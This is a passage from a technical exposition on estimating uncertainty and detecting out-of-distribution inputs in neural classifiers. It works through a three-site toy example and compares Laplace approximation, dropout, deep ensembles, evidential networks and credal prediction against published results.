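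Density also depends on how we record the data. Suppose the brightness of familiar images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every brightness in that range has a density of 1. If we record the square of the brightness instead, an image with brightness 0.1 has a density of 5 and one with brightness 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The darker image now has about nine times the density of the brighter one, even though the images and how often they occur haven't changed.

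The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies both by the same factor. It also compares how well two explanations account for an image, which is closer to the question of whether the image is unfamiliar. Van Amersfoort and colleagues collected results for separating pictures of clothing from digits, in which a likelihood-ratio method had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.955 for DUQ. But a ratio needs a second density, and if that density describes outliers, as in Meinke and Hein's method, the result depends on which outliers we choose.

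## Measuring disagreement among models that fit the data

A distance score flags an input that is unlike the training data, regardless of the classifier's answer. Another approach compares the answers of several models that all fit the training data. These models should agree where the data determine the class probability and differ elsewhere. In the three-site example, models that fit equally well can give class 1 a probability of 0.875 or 0.5 at x = 2, but all of them give about 0.5 at x = 0.

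Mutual information can measure this disagreement, but it is useful only if we have a set of models that differ where they should.

### Ways to obtain the models

Bayesian averaging starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before it sees any data. Bayes' rule then gives each setting of the weights a posterior probability:

posterior probability ∝ prior probability × product of the probabilities those weights give to the observed classes

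As MacKay recommended, a Bayesian neural network averages its outputs over all settings, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, because it includes every possible combination of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability, comes close for small networks but is very slow for large ones, so researchers use faster approximations.

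The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian distribution around a single trained network:

1. Train the network as usual and keep the best-fitting weights as the centre of the Gaussian.
2. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, including the penalty that corresponds to the prior. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move.
3. Invert this matrix to get the covariance Σ of the weights. Directions in which the loss is flat get a large variance.
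4. For a new input, compute the gradient g of the logit with respect to the weights. The variance of the logit is approximately gᵀΣg.
5. Average the class probabilities over the plausible logits.

Denker and LeCun used these steps to compute their error bars, and SNGP applies the same idea to its output layer. The method needs no retraining, but a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Practical versions keep only the Hessian's diagonal, factor the Hessian into smaller matrices, or treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

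*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports timings for these versions on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified the test images in 1.2 seconds. The last-layer version took 23 seconds to set up and 1.7 seconds to classify the images. A version that factored the Hessian for all layers took 78 seconds to set up and 151 seconds to classify them.

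Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network and no Hessian. Dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave dropout on after training and take the average and spread of the outputs over many passes. Each pass takes as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

Suppose we drop each hidden unit, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), in the three-site network 10% of the time. When the unit that responds to positive x is present, training still makes the probability at x = 4 equal to 0.98. When it is dropped, the logit is zero and the probability is 0.5. At x = 40, the passes give either almost 1 or 0.5. The standard deviation across passes is 0.11 at x = 2, 0.14 at x = 4 and 0.15 at x = 40. These numbers would be the same with a million observations per site in the same proportions, so the spread comes from the dropout rate and hardly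 reflects how much data we have.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. We average their softmax outputs and measure disagreement by how much those outputs differ. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. An ensemble can include solutions that lie far apart in weight space, whereas a Laplace approximation covers the region around a single solution.

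### The Laplace approximation on the three-site example

For the straight-line model, we can carry out the Laplace approximation by hand. We choose a flat prior, which favours no value of the weight or the bias, so the centre is the fitted model with w = 0.973 and b = 0. Each observation at a site with probability p adds p(1 − p)x² to the curvature for w and p(1 − p) to the curvature for b. The sums are

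curvature for w = 2 × 100 × 0.98 × 0.02 × 4² = 62.7

curvature for b = 2 × 100 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 28.9

The cross term is zero because the sites are symmetric, so the variance of w is 1/62.7 = 0.0159 and the variance of b is 1/28.9 = 0.0346. The variance of the logit at x is then 0.0159x² + 0.0346.

MacKay gave a simple approximation for the average probability, which he called the moderated output. For two classes, it divides the fitted logit by a factor that grows with the logit's variance before applying the logistic function:

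moderated logit = fitted logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the logit)

At x = 2, the variance is 0.098 and the factor is 1.019, so the logit falls from 1.946 to 1.909. The results for all four inputs are:

| x | Standard deviation of the logit | Probability, fitted logit ± 2 standard deviations | Fitted probability | Moderated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.976 |
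| 0 | 0.19 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| 40 | 5.05 | all almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.999992 |

The average probability at x = 2 hardly changes, and the plausible probabilities there cover a narrower range than at x = 0, where we have 100 observations. The model assumes that the logit is a straight line, so the observations at the three sites also count as evidence about every point in between. At x = 40, the plausible logits range widely, from about 29 to 49, but all of them give class 1 a probability of almost 1, so the models agree on the class.

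Moving further out makes little difference. The fitted logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio settles down. The moderated logit approaches

0.973 / √((π/8) × 0.0159) = 12.3

which corresponds to a probability of 0.999995. The moderated output can never exceed this value, however large x becomes.

MacKay's formula is inaccurate this far from the data and underestimates the confidence of the prediction. An exact average over the same Gaussian gives 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹² at x = 40. As x grows, the exact average approaches the probability that the slope w is positive, because every line with a positive slope eventually predicts class 1 with near-certainty. The fitted slope is 7.7 standard deviations above zero, so this limit is about 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

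### A ceiling on confidence

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a ceiling exists for ReLU networks with two classes. They gave the weights a Gaussian distribution and used MacKay's formula for the output. When only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with mean μ and covariance Σ, the confidence on an input that we scale up without limit is at most

logistic function of ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) × λ)

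Here λ, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, is the variance of the weights in the direction that the data determine most tightly. In the three-site example, ‖μ‖ is 0.973 and λ is 0.0159, so the theorem's bound equals the 0.999995 we found above. A similar bound holds if the weights in all layers are uncertain.

Hein and colleagues had shown that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence has no ceiling below 1, so the theorem is an improvement. With two classes, moderating the logit also never changes the predicted class, because the moderated logit has the same sign as the fitted one. Averaging over dropout samples, by contrast, can change the predicted class.

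But the limiting logit rises as we collect more data. The Hessian is a sum over observations, so collecting ten times as many at the same three sites divides the variance of w by ten and multiplies the limit by √10.

| Observations per site | Highest possible moderated probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.999995 |
| 1,000 | 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With 1,000 observations per site, the ceiling is about as high as the fitted line's probability at x = 40. The new observations are no closer to x = 40 than the old ones.

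A larger prior variance also lowers the ceiling on confidence far from the data, but it lowers confidence near the data too. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on images of uniform noise, so they tuned their method partly on outliers.

In one test, they trained networks on the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart, then tested them on noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100. The ordinary network had a mean confidence of 98.9% on this noise, and its AUROC for separating noise from familiar images was 0.11, far worse than chance. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, mean confidence on the noise fell to 50.6% and the AUROC rose to 0.995. Mean confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

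The theorem covers only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested classifiers with more, using noise multiplied by 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method separated the noise perfectly. On MNIST it failed, with 99.9% confidence on the noise and an AUROC of 0.10, while the version that covered all layers reached an AUROC of 0.97. The benefits were much smaller for unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964.

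### Which models we compare

The plausible models in the three-site calculation agree at x = 40 because they are all straight lines, and straight lines that fit the three sites make similar predictions there. A deep ensemble of straight-line models would show no disagreement at any input, because the loss has only one minimum and every member would end up with w = 0.973.

Networks with inactive units behave differently. Suppose each member of an ensemble also has the inactive unit max(0, x − 10), with a random starting output weight v. Training without weight decay leaves v unchanged, and the member predicts class 0 at x = 40 if v is below −1.297. If we draw v from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the average prediction of a very large ensemble depends on the standard deviation of that distribution:

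| Standard deviation of v | Share of members that predict class 0 at x = 40 | Average probability of class 1 at x = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.001% | 0.99999 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 |

The members disagree at x = 40 because their initial weights differed, and we chose how much those weights differed. No test on new cases from the three sites could show which row of the table is right.

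A small ensemble may miss the disagreement altogether. With a standard deviation of 1, each member has a 90% chance of predicting class 1, so all five members of an ensemble predict class 1 about 60% of the time.

Weight decay makes the ensemble behave differently from the Bayesian methods here, because it pulls v towards zero in every member. After long enough training, the members agree at x = 40. A Laplace approximation also centres v on zero, but the data don't constrain v, so its variance stays at its prior value. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the moderated probability at x = 40 is 0.88.

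### Adding infinitely many inactive units

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, used such units to remove the ceiling's main weakness. In a network with finitely many units, the mean of the logit eventually grows in proportion to distance and its variance in proportion to distance squared, so the mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate and confidence settles at a constant. For confidence to fall to an even split, the variance has to grow faster than distance squared.

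It does so if new uncertain units keep becoming active as the input moves outwards. Kristiadi and colleagues imagine infinitely many ReLU units whose bends are spread evenly along the input axis in both directions from the origin. Each output weight has mean zero and a tiny variance. With one input, the units that are active at x together add a variance of

s²|x|³ / 3

where s² sets the overall scale. The variance now grows with the cube of the distance, so the moderated logit shrinks in proportion to 1/√|x|. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. Nobody has to train the extra units. They leave the mean of the logit unchanged, so we can simply add their variance to that of a finished network.

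For the three-site example, the moderated probabilities are:

| x | Laplace alone | With extra units, s² = 0.01 | With extra units, s² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.942 |
| 40 | 0.999992 | 0.982 | 0.792 |
| 400 | 0.999995 | 0.792 | 0.605 |

With s² = 0.1, the model is less confident at x = 40 than at x = 4, which no choice of temperature could produce. The extra units have almost no effect at x = 2, because the variance they add is small near the origin, whether or not there are observations there. The data from the three sites also don't determine the value of s².

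In real networks, the added variance also has little effect on unfamiliar images whose pixel values are in the normal range. An image can be close to the training data in its pixel values but far from it in its features, so Kristiadi and colleagues also added units on the features of each hidden layer. They tuned the scale either on familiar images alone or on both familiar images and noise images. Including noise images improved the detection of unfamiliar images but made the network's calibration slightly worse.

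### The prior over functions

A prior over weights, combined with an architecture, implies a prior over functions, which sets which functions are plausible before any data arrive. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that this prior over functions determines how uncertain a Bayesian network is away from its training data, and that Bayes' rule does not by itself make the network uncertain there.

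They illustrate the argument with a model that allows only two hypotheses, which differ at every input. For the three-site example, let the first hypothesis be the fitted line. The second has a logit 1 lower at each of the three sites and predicts class 0 at x = 40. If we consider both equally likely at first, we are completely unsure about x = 40. The 300 observations then favour the first hypothesis by more than a million to one. Applying Bayes' rule correctly has made us certain about x = 40, even though we observed nothing near it.

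A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which SNGP approximates, works much better. D'Angelo and Henning explain that its prior variance is the same at every input and that each observation reduces the variance nearby, so the remaining variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training data.

Ordinary networks imply different priors. If a network's random weights are suitably scaled, its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide, with a kernel that depends on the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning used this result to calculate the uncertainty exactly for two clusters of points in the plane, treating the labels as numbers to predict. The exact calculation ruled out poor approximation as the cause of any problem.

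For a ReLU network, the prior variance differs across inputs and the kernel doesn't act like a measure of distance, so the uncertainty followed the location of the data much less closely than it did with the RBF kernel. Networks with cosine or RBF units did better because their kernels resemble the RBF kernel. When D'Angelo and Henning ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of moderate width, the uncertainty looked much the same as it did for infinitely wide networks.

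The scale of the weights matters as well as the architecture. Another experiment compared two priors over the weights of the same network. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different, as it is for the three values in the table of v.

They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits. Its highest uncertainty on a familiar digit was much greater than its lowest uncertainty on a picture of clothing. These are the two most extreme images, so the comparison shows only that ranking images by uncertainty can go wrong.

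One response is to choose a prior that behaves like the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning point out that existing methods for imposing such a prior on a network's weights work only over a region of inputs that we specify in advance. For images, choosing that region is much like choosing outliers to train on. D'Angelo and Henning add that the density argument probably fails when inputs have many dimensions.

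High uncertainty away from the data can also conflict with good predictions. D'Angelo and Henning generated data from a repeating pattern and fitted two Gaussian processes, one with an RBF kernel and one with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic version had about half the squared error on held-out data (0.014 compared with 0.029), but it was confident far outside the range of the observations. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues. The more we know about how a function behaves where we have no data, the less we can use its uncertainty to work out where the data are.

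They suggest testing a network by searching for inputs on which it is certain and checking whether those inputs look like the training data. This reverses the usual test, which shows the network a few collections of unfamiliar images.

### Uncertainty that stops changing

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies what happens when one feature grows without limit and the others stay the same, because in medical data a single measurement, such as a blood value, may be far outside its usual range. As in Hein and colleagues' proof, the input eventually stays in one linear region. If every logit depends on every feature there, each logit goes to plus or minus infinity and the softmax output approaches a fixed value.

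Ulmer and Cinà proved that the uncertainty of such a classifier converges to a fixed level as an input moves away from the data, and they extended this result to ensembles and to methods that sample weights from an approximate posterior. Each model's output converges, so the average and the spread of the outputs converge too, as do the entropy of the average, the variance across models and mutual information. They conclude that these methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs, because a reliable detector should become more uncertain as the input moves away.

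The ensemble with the unit max(0, x − 10) has this property. With a standard deviation of 1, the average probability of class 1 is 0.90 at x = 40. At x = 4,000 it is 0.83, because more members have a negative final slope, and it hardly changes after that. But the fixed level can be high. If half the members predicted each class, the mutual information would settle at 1 bit, its maximum for two classes, which is enough to flag every distant input. Kristiadi and colleagues' networks also approach a fixed level, and most of them detected scaled noise well. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps increasing with distance, but whether the final level is high enough depends on how many models predict each class.

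### Tests of ensembles

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods on data increasingly far from the training distribution, such as images rotated or distorted by increasing amounts. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, but deep ensembles generally held up best. Temperature scaling, which had worked well on data from the training distribution, became much less reliable.

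Probabilities that stay more accurate under a shift don't necessarily separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Kristiadi and colleagues included a deep ensemble in their tests of the infinite-feature method. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, averaged over five collections, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower percentages are better.

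| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| The same, with infinite features | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| The same, also tuned on noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The ensemble beat the single network on MNIST and SVHN but did worse on both CIFAR datasets. However, these results come from one set of networks, and ensembles did clearly better than a single network in the *probly* comparison. On CIFAR-100, every method in the table accepted well over half of the unfamiliar images.

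In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods, including a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process, on three artificial two-class datasets for which they knew the true class probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the methods based on neural networks gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data for out-of-distribution inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond these datasets and methods.

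They also explain why good calibration and caution can conflict. Suppose we have N observations at a point, s of them in class 1, and our prior counts as α imaginary observations of each class. The estimated probability of class 1 is then

(s + α) / (N + 2α)

This estimate is unbiased only if α is zero. But with α = 0, a single observation of class 1 gives a probability of 1 with a variance of 0, which means complete certainty. A larger α keeps the estimate nearer to 0.5 when there is little data, but it adds a bias that disappears as N grows. Testing on familiar data can't show whether α was sensible, because N is large there.

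### When more data make detection worse

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior over a model's weights shrinks to a point and the epistemic uncertainty disappears. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be a measure of whether an input is unfamiliar.

They demonstrated this with the last-layer Laplace approximation. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear layer to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights. The ceiling in the three-site example rises for the same reason.

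One can reply that uncertainty about labels should shrink as the data grow. The posterior describes what we don't know about the relation between features and classes, and we learn about that relation from more labelled images. If the logit really is a straight line, 1,000 observations per site justify near-certainty about the class at x = 40. Li and colleagues' diagnosis supports this reply, since they say that the uncertainty concerns class labels and not whether an input comes from the training distribution. One can therefore defend Bayesian averaging as a way to predict labels while accepting that it is poor at detecting inputs from outside that distribution.

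The experiment also depends on its small family of models. Li and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained only a linear layer, so enough data can determine all of its weights. When a model has units that are inactive on familiar data, that data can never determine those units' weights. At x = 40, the disagreement about v would remain even after a million observations at each of the three sites, but its size would still be what we chose before seeing any data.

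## Training a network to report how much evidence it has

An ensemble approximates a second-order distribution with several trained networks. A single network can output such a distribution directly if its last layer produces the distribution's parameters instead of class probabilities. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of this approach, calls it evidential deep learning and defines it as a family of methods that let a network fall back on a uniform prior for unknown inputs.

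### Counting observations with a Dirichlet distribution

With two classes, the usual choice is a beta distribution over the probability of class 1. If we start by treating every probability as equally plausible and then observe n₁ cases of class 1 and n₀ of class 0, the result is Beta(n₁ + 1, n₀ + 1). For Beta(a, b), the mean is a / (a + b) and the standard deviation is

√(mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1))

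With no observations we have Beta(1, 1), which is uniform and has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. After 50 observations of each class we have Beta(51, 51), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.05. A network that output these two pairs of numbers could distinguish x = 0 from x = 40 in a single pass.

The Dirichlet distribution extends this to K classes, with one parameter α_k per class. If S is the sum of the parameters, the mean probability of class k is α_k / S. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) calls α_k − 1 the evidence for class k and K / S the uncertainty. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, S is 50 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. This scheme comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, where one can assign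 belief to the whole list of classes without dividing it among them.

### Three ways to set the parameters

Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax layer with a function that can't be negative, such as a ReLU, and treat its outputs as the evidence. For each training example, the loss is

sum over classes of [(y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)] + λ × penalty

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and m_k is the mean probability of class k. The first term is the squared error and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. To compute the penalty, we set the evidence for the correct class to zero and measure how far the resulting distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. Its weight λ rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

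Suppose the correct class is class 1 and the network outputs 8 units of evidence for it and none for class 0. The mean probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the squared error is 0.02, the variance term is 0.016 and the penalty is zero. If the network outputs 89 and 9 units instead, the means stay the same and the variance term falls to 0.002, but the 9 units for the wrong class raise the penalty to 1.40.

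Malinin and Gales proposed prior networks in 2018. A prior network is trained to match a target distribution for each input. For a familiar input, the target is a distribution such as Beta(101, 1), with a large number added to the parameter of the correct class. For an outlier, the target is uniform, so the training data must include outliers.

PostNet, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, was a response to the fact that a network's direct outputs can take any value on unseen inputs. It calculates the parameters from a density model of the features:

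α_k = 1 + number of training examples in class k × density of class k at the input's features

Far from the training features, the density is close to zero, so the evidence is too. The product isn't a true count, because a density depends on the units of the features.

### What the evidential loss rewards

We can calculate which outputs minimise Sensoy and colleagues' loss in the three-site example, assuming λ is 1 and the network can fit each site separately.

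| x | Observations of class 1 and class 0 | Uncertainty from the true counts | Evidence that minimises the loss | Resulting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 and 2 | 0.02 | 15.3 and 0 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 2 | none | 1 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 40 | none | 1 | undetermined | undetermined |

At x = 0, half the labels contradict any evidence the network outputs, so the penalty keeps the evidence near zero. The network then gives a site with 100 observations an uncertainty of 0.89, almost the same as for a site with none. As with cross-entropy, collecting more observations in the same proportions wouldn't change these results.

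The evidence can be far too high at x = 40. A ReLU network that outputs 3.8x units of evidence for class 1 when x is positive is correct at x = 4, but it outputs about 150 units at x = 40. Its uncertainty there is 0.01, lower than at any of the three sites.

### Why labels don't reveal the amount of evidence

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the problem is more general than one choice of loss. Their argument has these steps:

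1. Each training example supplies one class label. A loss can therefore compare the network's output only with a label.
2. Labels are enough for learning class probabilities, because cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the observed shares.
3. Learning a second-order distribution in the same way would require a sample of class-probability vectors drawn from it. No such sample can exist, because the true class probabilities at an input are fixed. The spread of the distribution describes what the learner knows, and the data contain no correct value for it.
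4. If we simply average an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy over the second-order distribution, the best choice is to put all the weight on one point. At x = 0, Beta(51, 51) has an average loss of 0.698, while complete certainty that the probability is 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Certainty has the lowest loss however few observations there are.
5. A penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution prevents this, but the spread then depends on the weight of the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

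They conclude that minimising such a loss gives the network no incentive to represent its uncertainty faithfully. They also prove that several losses fail at least one of two minimal requirements: uncertainty should fall on average as data accumulate, and it should vanish with unlimited data. Their theorems cover penalties that are too weak or too strong, and they acknowledge that neither theorem might apply to some weights in between.

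Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in these proofs, which treat the entropy of a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive weight on an entropy penalty rules out complete certainty. But Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They prove that PostNet, the later version of prior networks and several related methods all aim for the same output on familiar inputs:

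α_k = 1 + (true probability of class k) / λ

The total evidence is therefore always 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, the target is Beta(51, 51) at x = 0 and Beta(99, 3) at x = 4. These targets are correct for 100 observations per site, but they would be the same for ten observations or a million.

Minimising a loss can give the right amount of evidence if the loss includes the penalty only once for all the observations at a site. With cross-entropy, λ = 1 and a uniform prior, the minimum at x = 0 is then Beta(51, 51), the same posterior that Bayes' rule gives. Evidential networks instead apply the penalty to every training example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples.

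Bengs and colleagues' simulation of coin tosses seems to follow the single-penalty pattern. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (a uniform distribution). For a fair coin with λ = 1, uncertainty fell from 8.2 after 100 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. But 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 gave the same uncertainty, 6.5, as 10,000 tosses with λ = 10, so the result depended on λ as well as on the amount of data.

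A coin is also an unusually easy case, because every toss is evidence about the same probability. A photograph usually appears in a training set only once. To say how much evidence there is about its class, we have to decide which other photographs count and how much, and the labels don't determine that.

### Comparing the reported uncertainty with a reference

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues compared evidential networks with a reference distribution in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). To build the reference, they drew 100 new training sets of the same size from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied at each input.

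The task had one input and two classes. All the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, but the test inputs ranged from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, a network trained on the averaged loss reported almost complete certainty everywhere, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty widened the distribution, but the distribution still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Other values of λ didn't significantly reduce the mismatch.

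Jürgens and colleagues also tested a loss that depends only on the mean of the second-order distribution. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) have the same mean, so they have the same loss. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights, the predicted Beta parameters varied widely, though adding a penalty to the loss reduced this variation.

The reference depends on the type of network, and Jürgens and colleagues don't treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. In the three-site example, straight lines fitted to new samples would nearly all agree at x = 40, so a network that matched the reference would still be far too confident there.

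When Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy rose, but the epistemic uncertainty of the evidential networks stayed almost constant. The aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

To fix this, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches their predictions. This detected unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones better than the standard evidential methods, especially with CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty did shrink as the data grew. Training takes more compute, though a prediction still takes only one pass. But the last network learns to match the others only at the training inputs.

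### When a ranking is enough

The main argument for evidential networks is that they can be useful without reporting the right amount of evidence. To detect OOD inputs, a network only has to report less evidence for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains others' strong published results. Shen and colleagues also regard evidential networks as usable OOD detectors. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection always improved with smaller values of λ, which make the target evidence for familiar images enormous.

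Sensoy and colleagues' original experiments support the argument. They trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters. On the letters, the evidential network's class probabilities were much closer to equal than those of dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. When they gradually rotated a handwritten 1, an ordinary network classified it with high confidence as a 2 and then a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. The drift described by Kang and colleagues may help here, because smaller features tend to produce less evidence.

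Evidential networks may not rank inputs correctly by uncertainty either. In the three-site example, the network can be more certain at x = 40 than at x = 4, and evidential methods were among the worst OOD detectors in the *probly* comparison by Hofman and colleagues. Some uses also need the uncertainty value itself to be accurate. For example, an uncertainty of 0.89 after 100 observations would mislead someone deciding whether to collect more labels at x = 0.

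### Returning a set of probabilities

A credal predictor returns a set of plausible class-probability vectors without ranking them by plausibility. With two classes, the set is a range for the probability of class 1. A narrow range around 0.5 means we know the classes overlap, while a range from 0 to 1 means we know nothing about their probabilities.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build this set from the training examples near an input. Their method, CreWare, starts with an ordinary trained network and the features of all its training examples:

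1. For a new input, give each training example a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with the distance between their features, following a Gaussian curve.
2. Add up the weights of the examples in each class. These sums are the evidence for the classes, and their total is e.
3. Divide each class's evidence by e to get a local estimate q of the class probabilities.
4. Keep every probability vector p that explains the weighted examples nearly as well as q does. The likelihood of p must be at least a fraction t of the likelihood of q, which is equivalent to

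sum over classes of q_k ln(q_k / p_k) ≤ ln(1/t) / e

5. For each class, record the lowest and highest probability in this set.

The right-hand side shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the set narrows. When e approaches zero, every probability vector is allowed.

CreWare measures the size of the set by the difference between the highest and lowest probability of each class, averaged over classes. It also uses the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. For the three-site example, we can use x as the only feature, a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1, and t = 0.15. With plenty of data, this value of t corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval.

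| x | Evidence | Range for class 1 | Width | Entropy difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.94 to 0.997 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 40 | practically 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures are highest at x = 40, and complete ignorance gets the maximum of 1 bit, which it does not with mutual information. The measures differ on x = 4 and x = 0, which have the same number of observations, because entropy changes quickly near a probability of 1 and slowly near 0.5. At x = 2, the result depends on how far we let evidence spread. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the evidence there falls to 0.07 and the range becomes almost 0 to 1.

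To report how much evidence it has, a network must account for the training data near each input. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a constant to one class's logit and finds how large it can be before the training data become too improbable. This needs no retraining and works on large existing models, but the permitted constants are the same for every input. In the three-site example with t = 0.15, the logit can move by only about 0.36 in either direction. This gives a sensible probability range of 0.41 to 0.59 at x = 0, but at x = 40 every allowed probability is still almost 1.

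Löhr and colleagues tested CreWare on images of blood cells that they corrupted by increasing amounts. As accuracy fell, CreWare's sets grew substantially, while those of other credal methods barely grew. They also measured how well the entropy difference separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, using a much stricter t of 0.95.

| Unfamiliar images | CreWare, AUROC | Best other credal method | Shifted logits |
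|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.859 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.911 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.871 |

The gains over the best alternatives are small, but those alternatives need several trained networks. The comparison included only credal methods, so it doesn't show whether the set detects unfamiliar images better than a simple distance between features would.

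A credal set can also guide a decision. In a simulated driving task, the shorter route crossed three hazardous cells and led to a crash in about 27% of drives. An agent that used only the observed crash rates took this route when its data contained no crashes, even if it followed a cautious rule meant to avoid the worst outcomes. An agent that applied the same rule to credal sets always avoided the route and never crashed. After five observations without a crash, for example, a crash probability of up to 0.32 is still plausible at t = 0.15.

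Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that CreWare depends on the network's features, so feature collapse can give an unfamiliar input a narrow range. They also leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees.

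## What can be guaranteed about when to abstain

Conformal prediction, like CreWare, returns a set instead of a single answer, but the sets in conformal prediction contain classes rather than probabilities. There is a proof of how often these sets contain the correct class. Other proofs establish limits on how often a learner answers wrongly, or show when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Each proof assumes something about how new inputs relate to the training data, and these assumptions largely determine what a method does at x = 2 and x = 40.

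### Split conformal prediction

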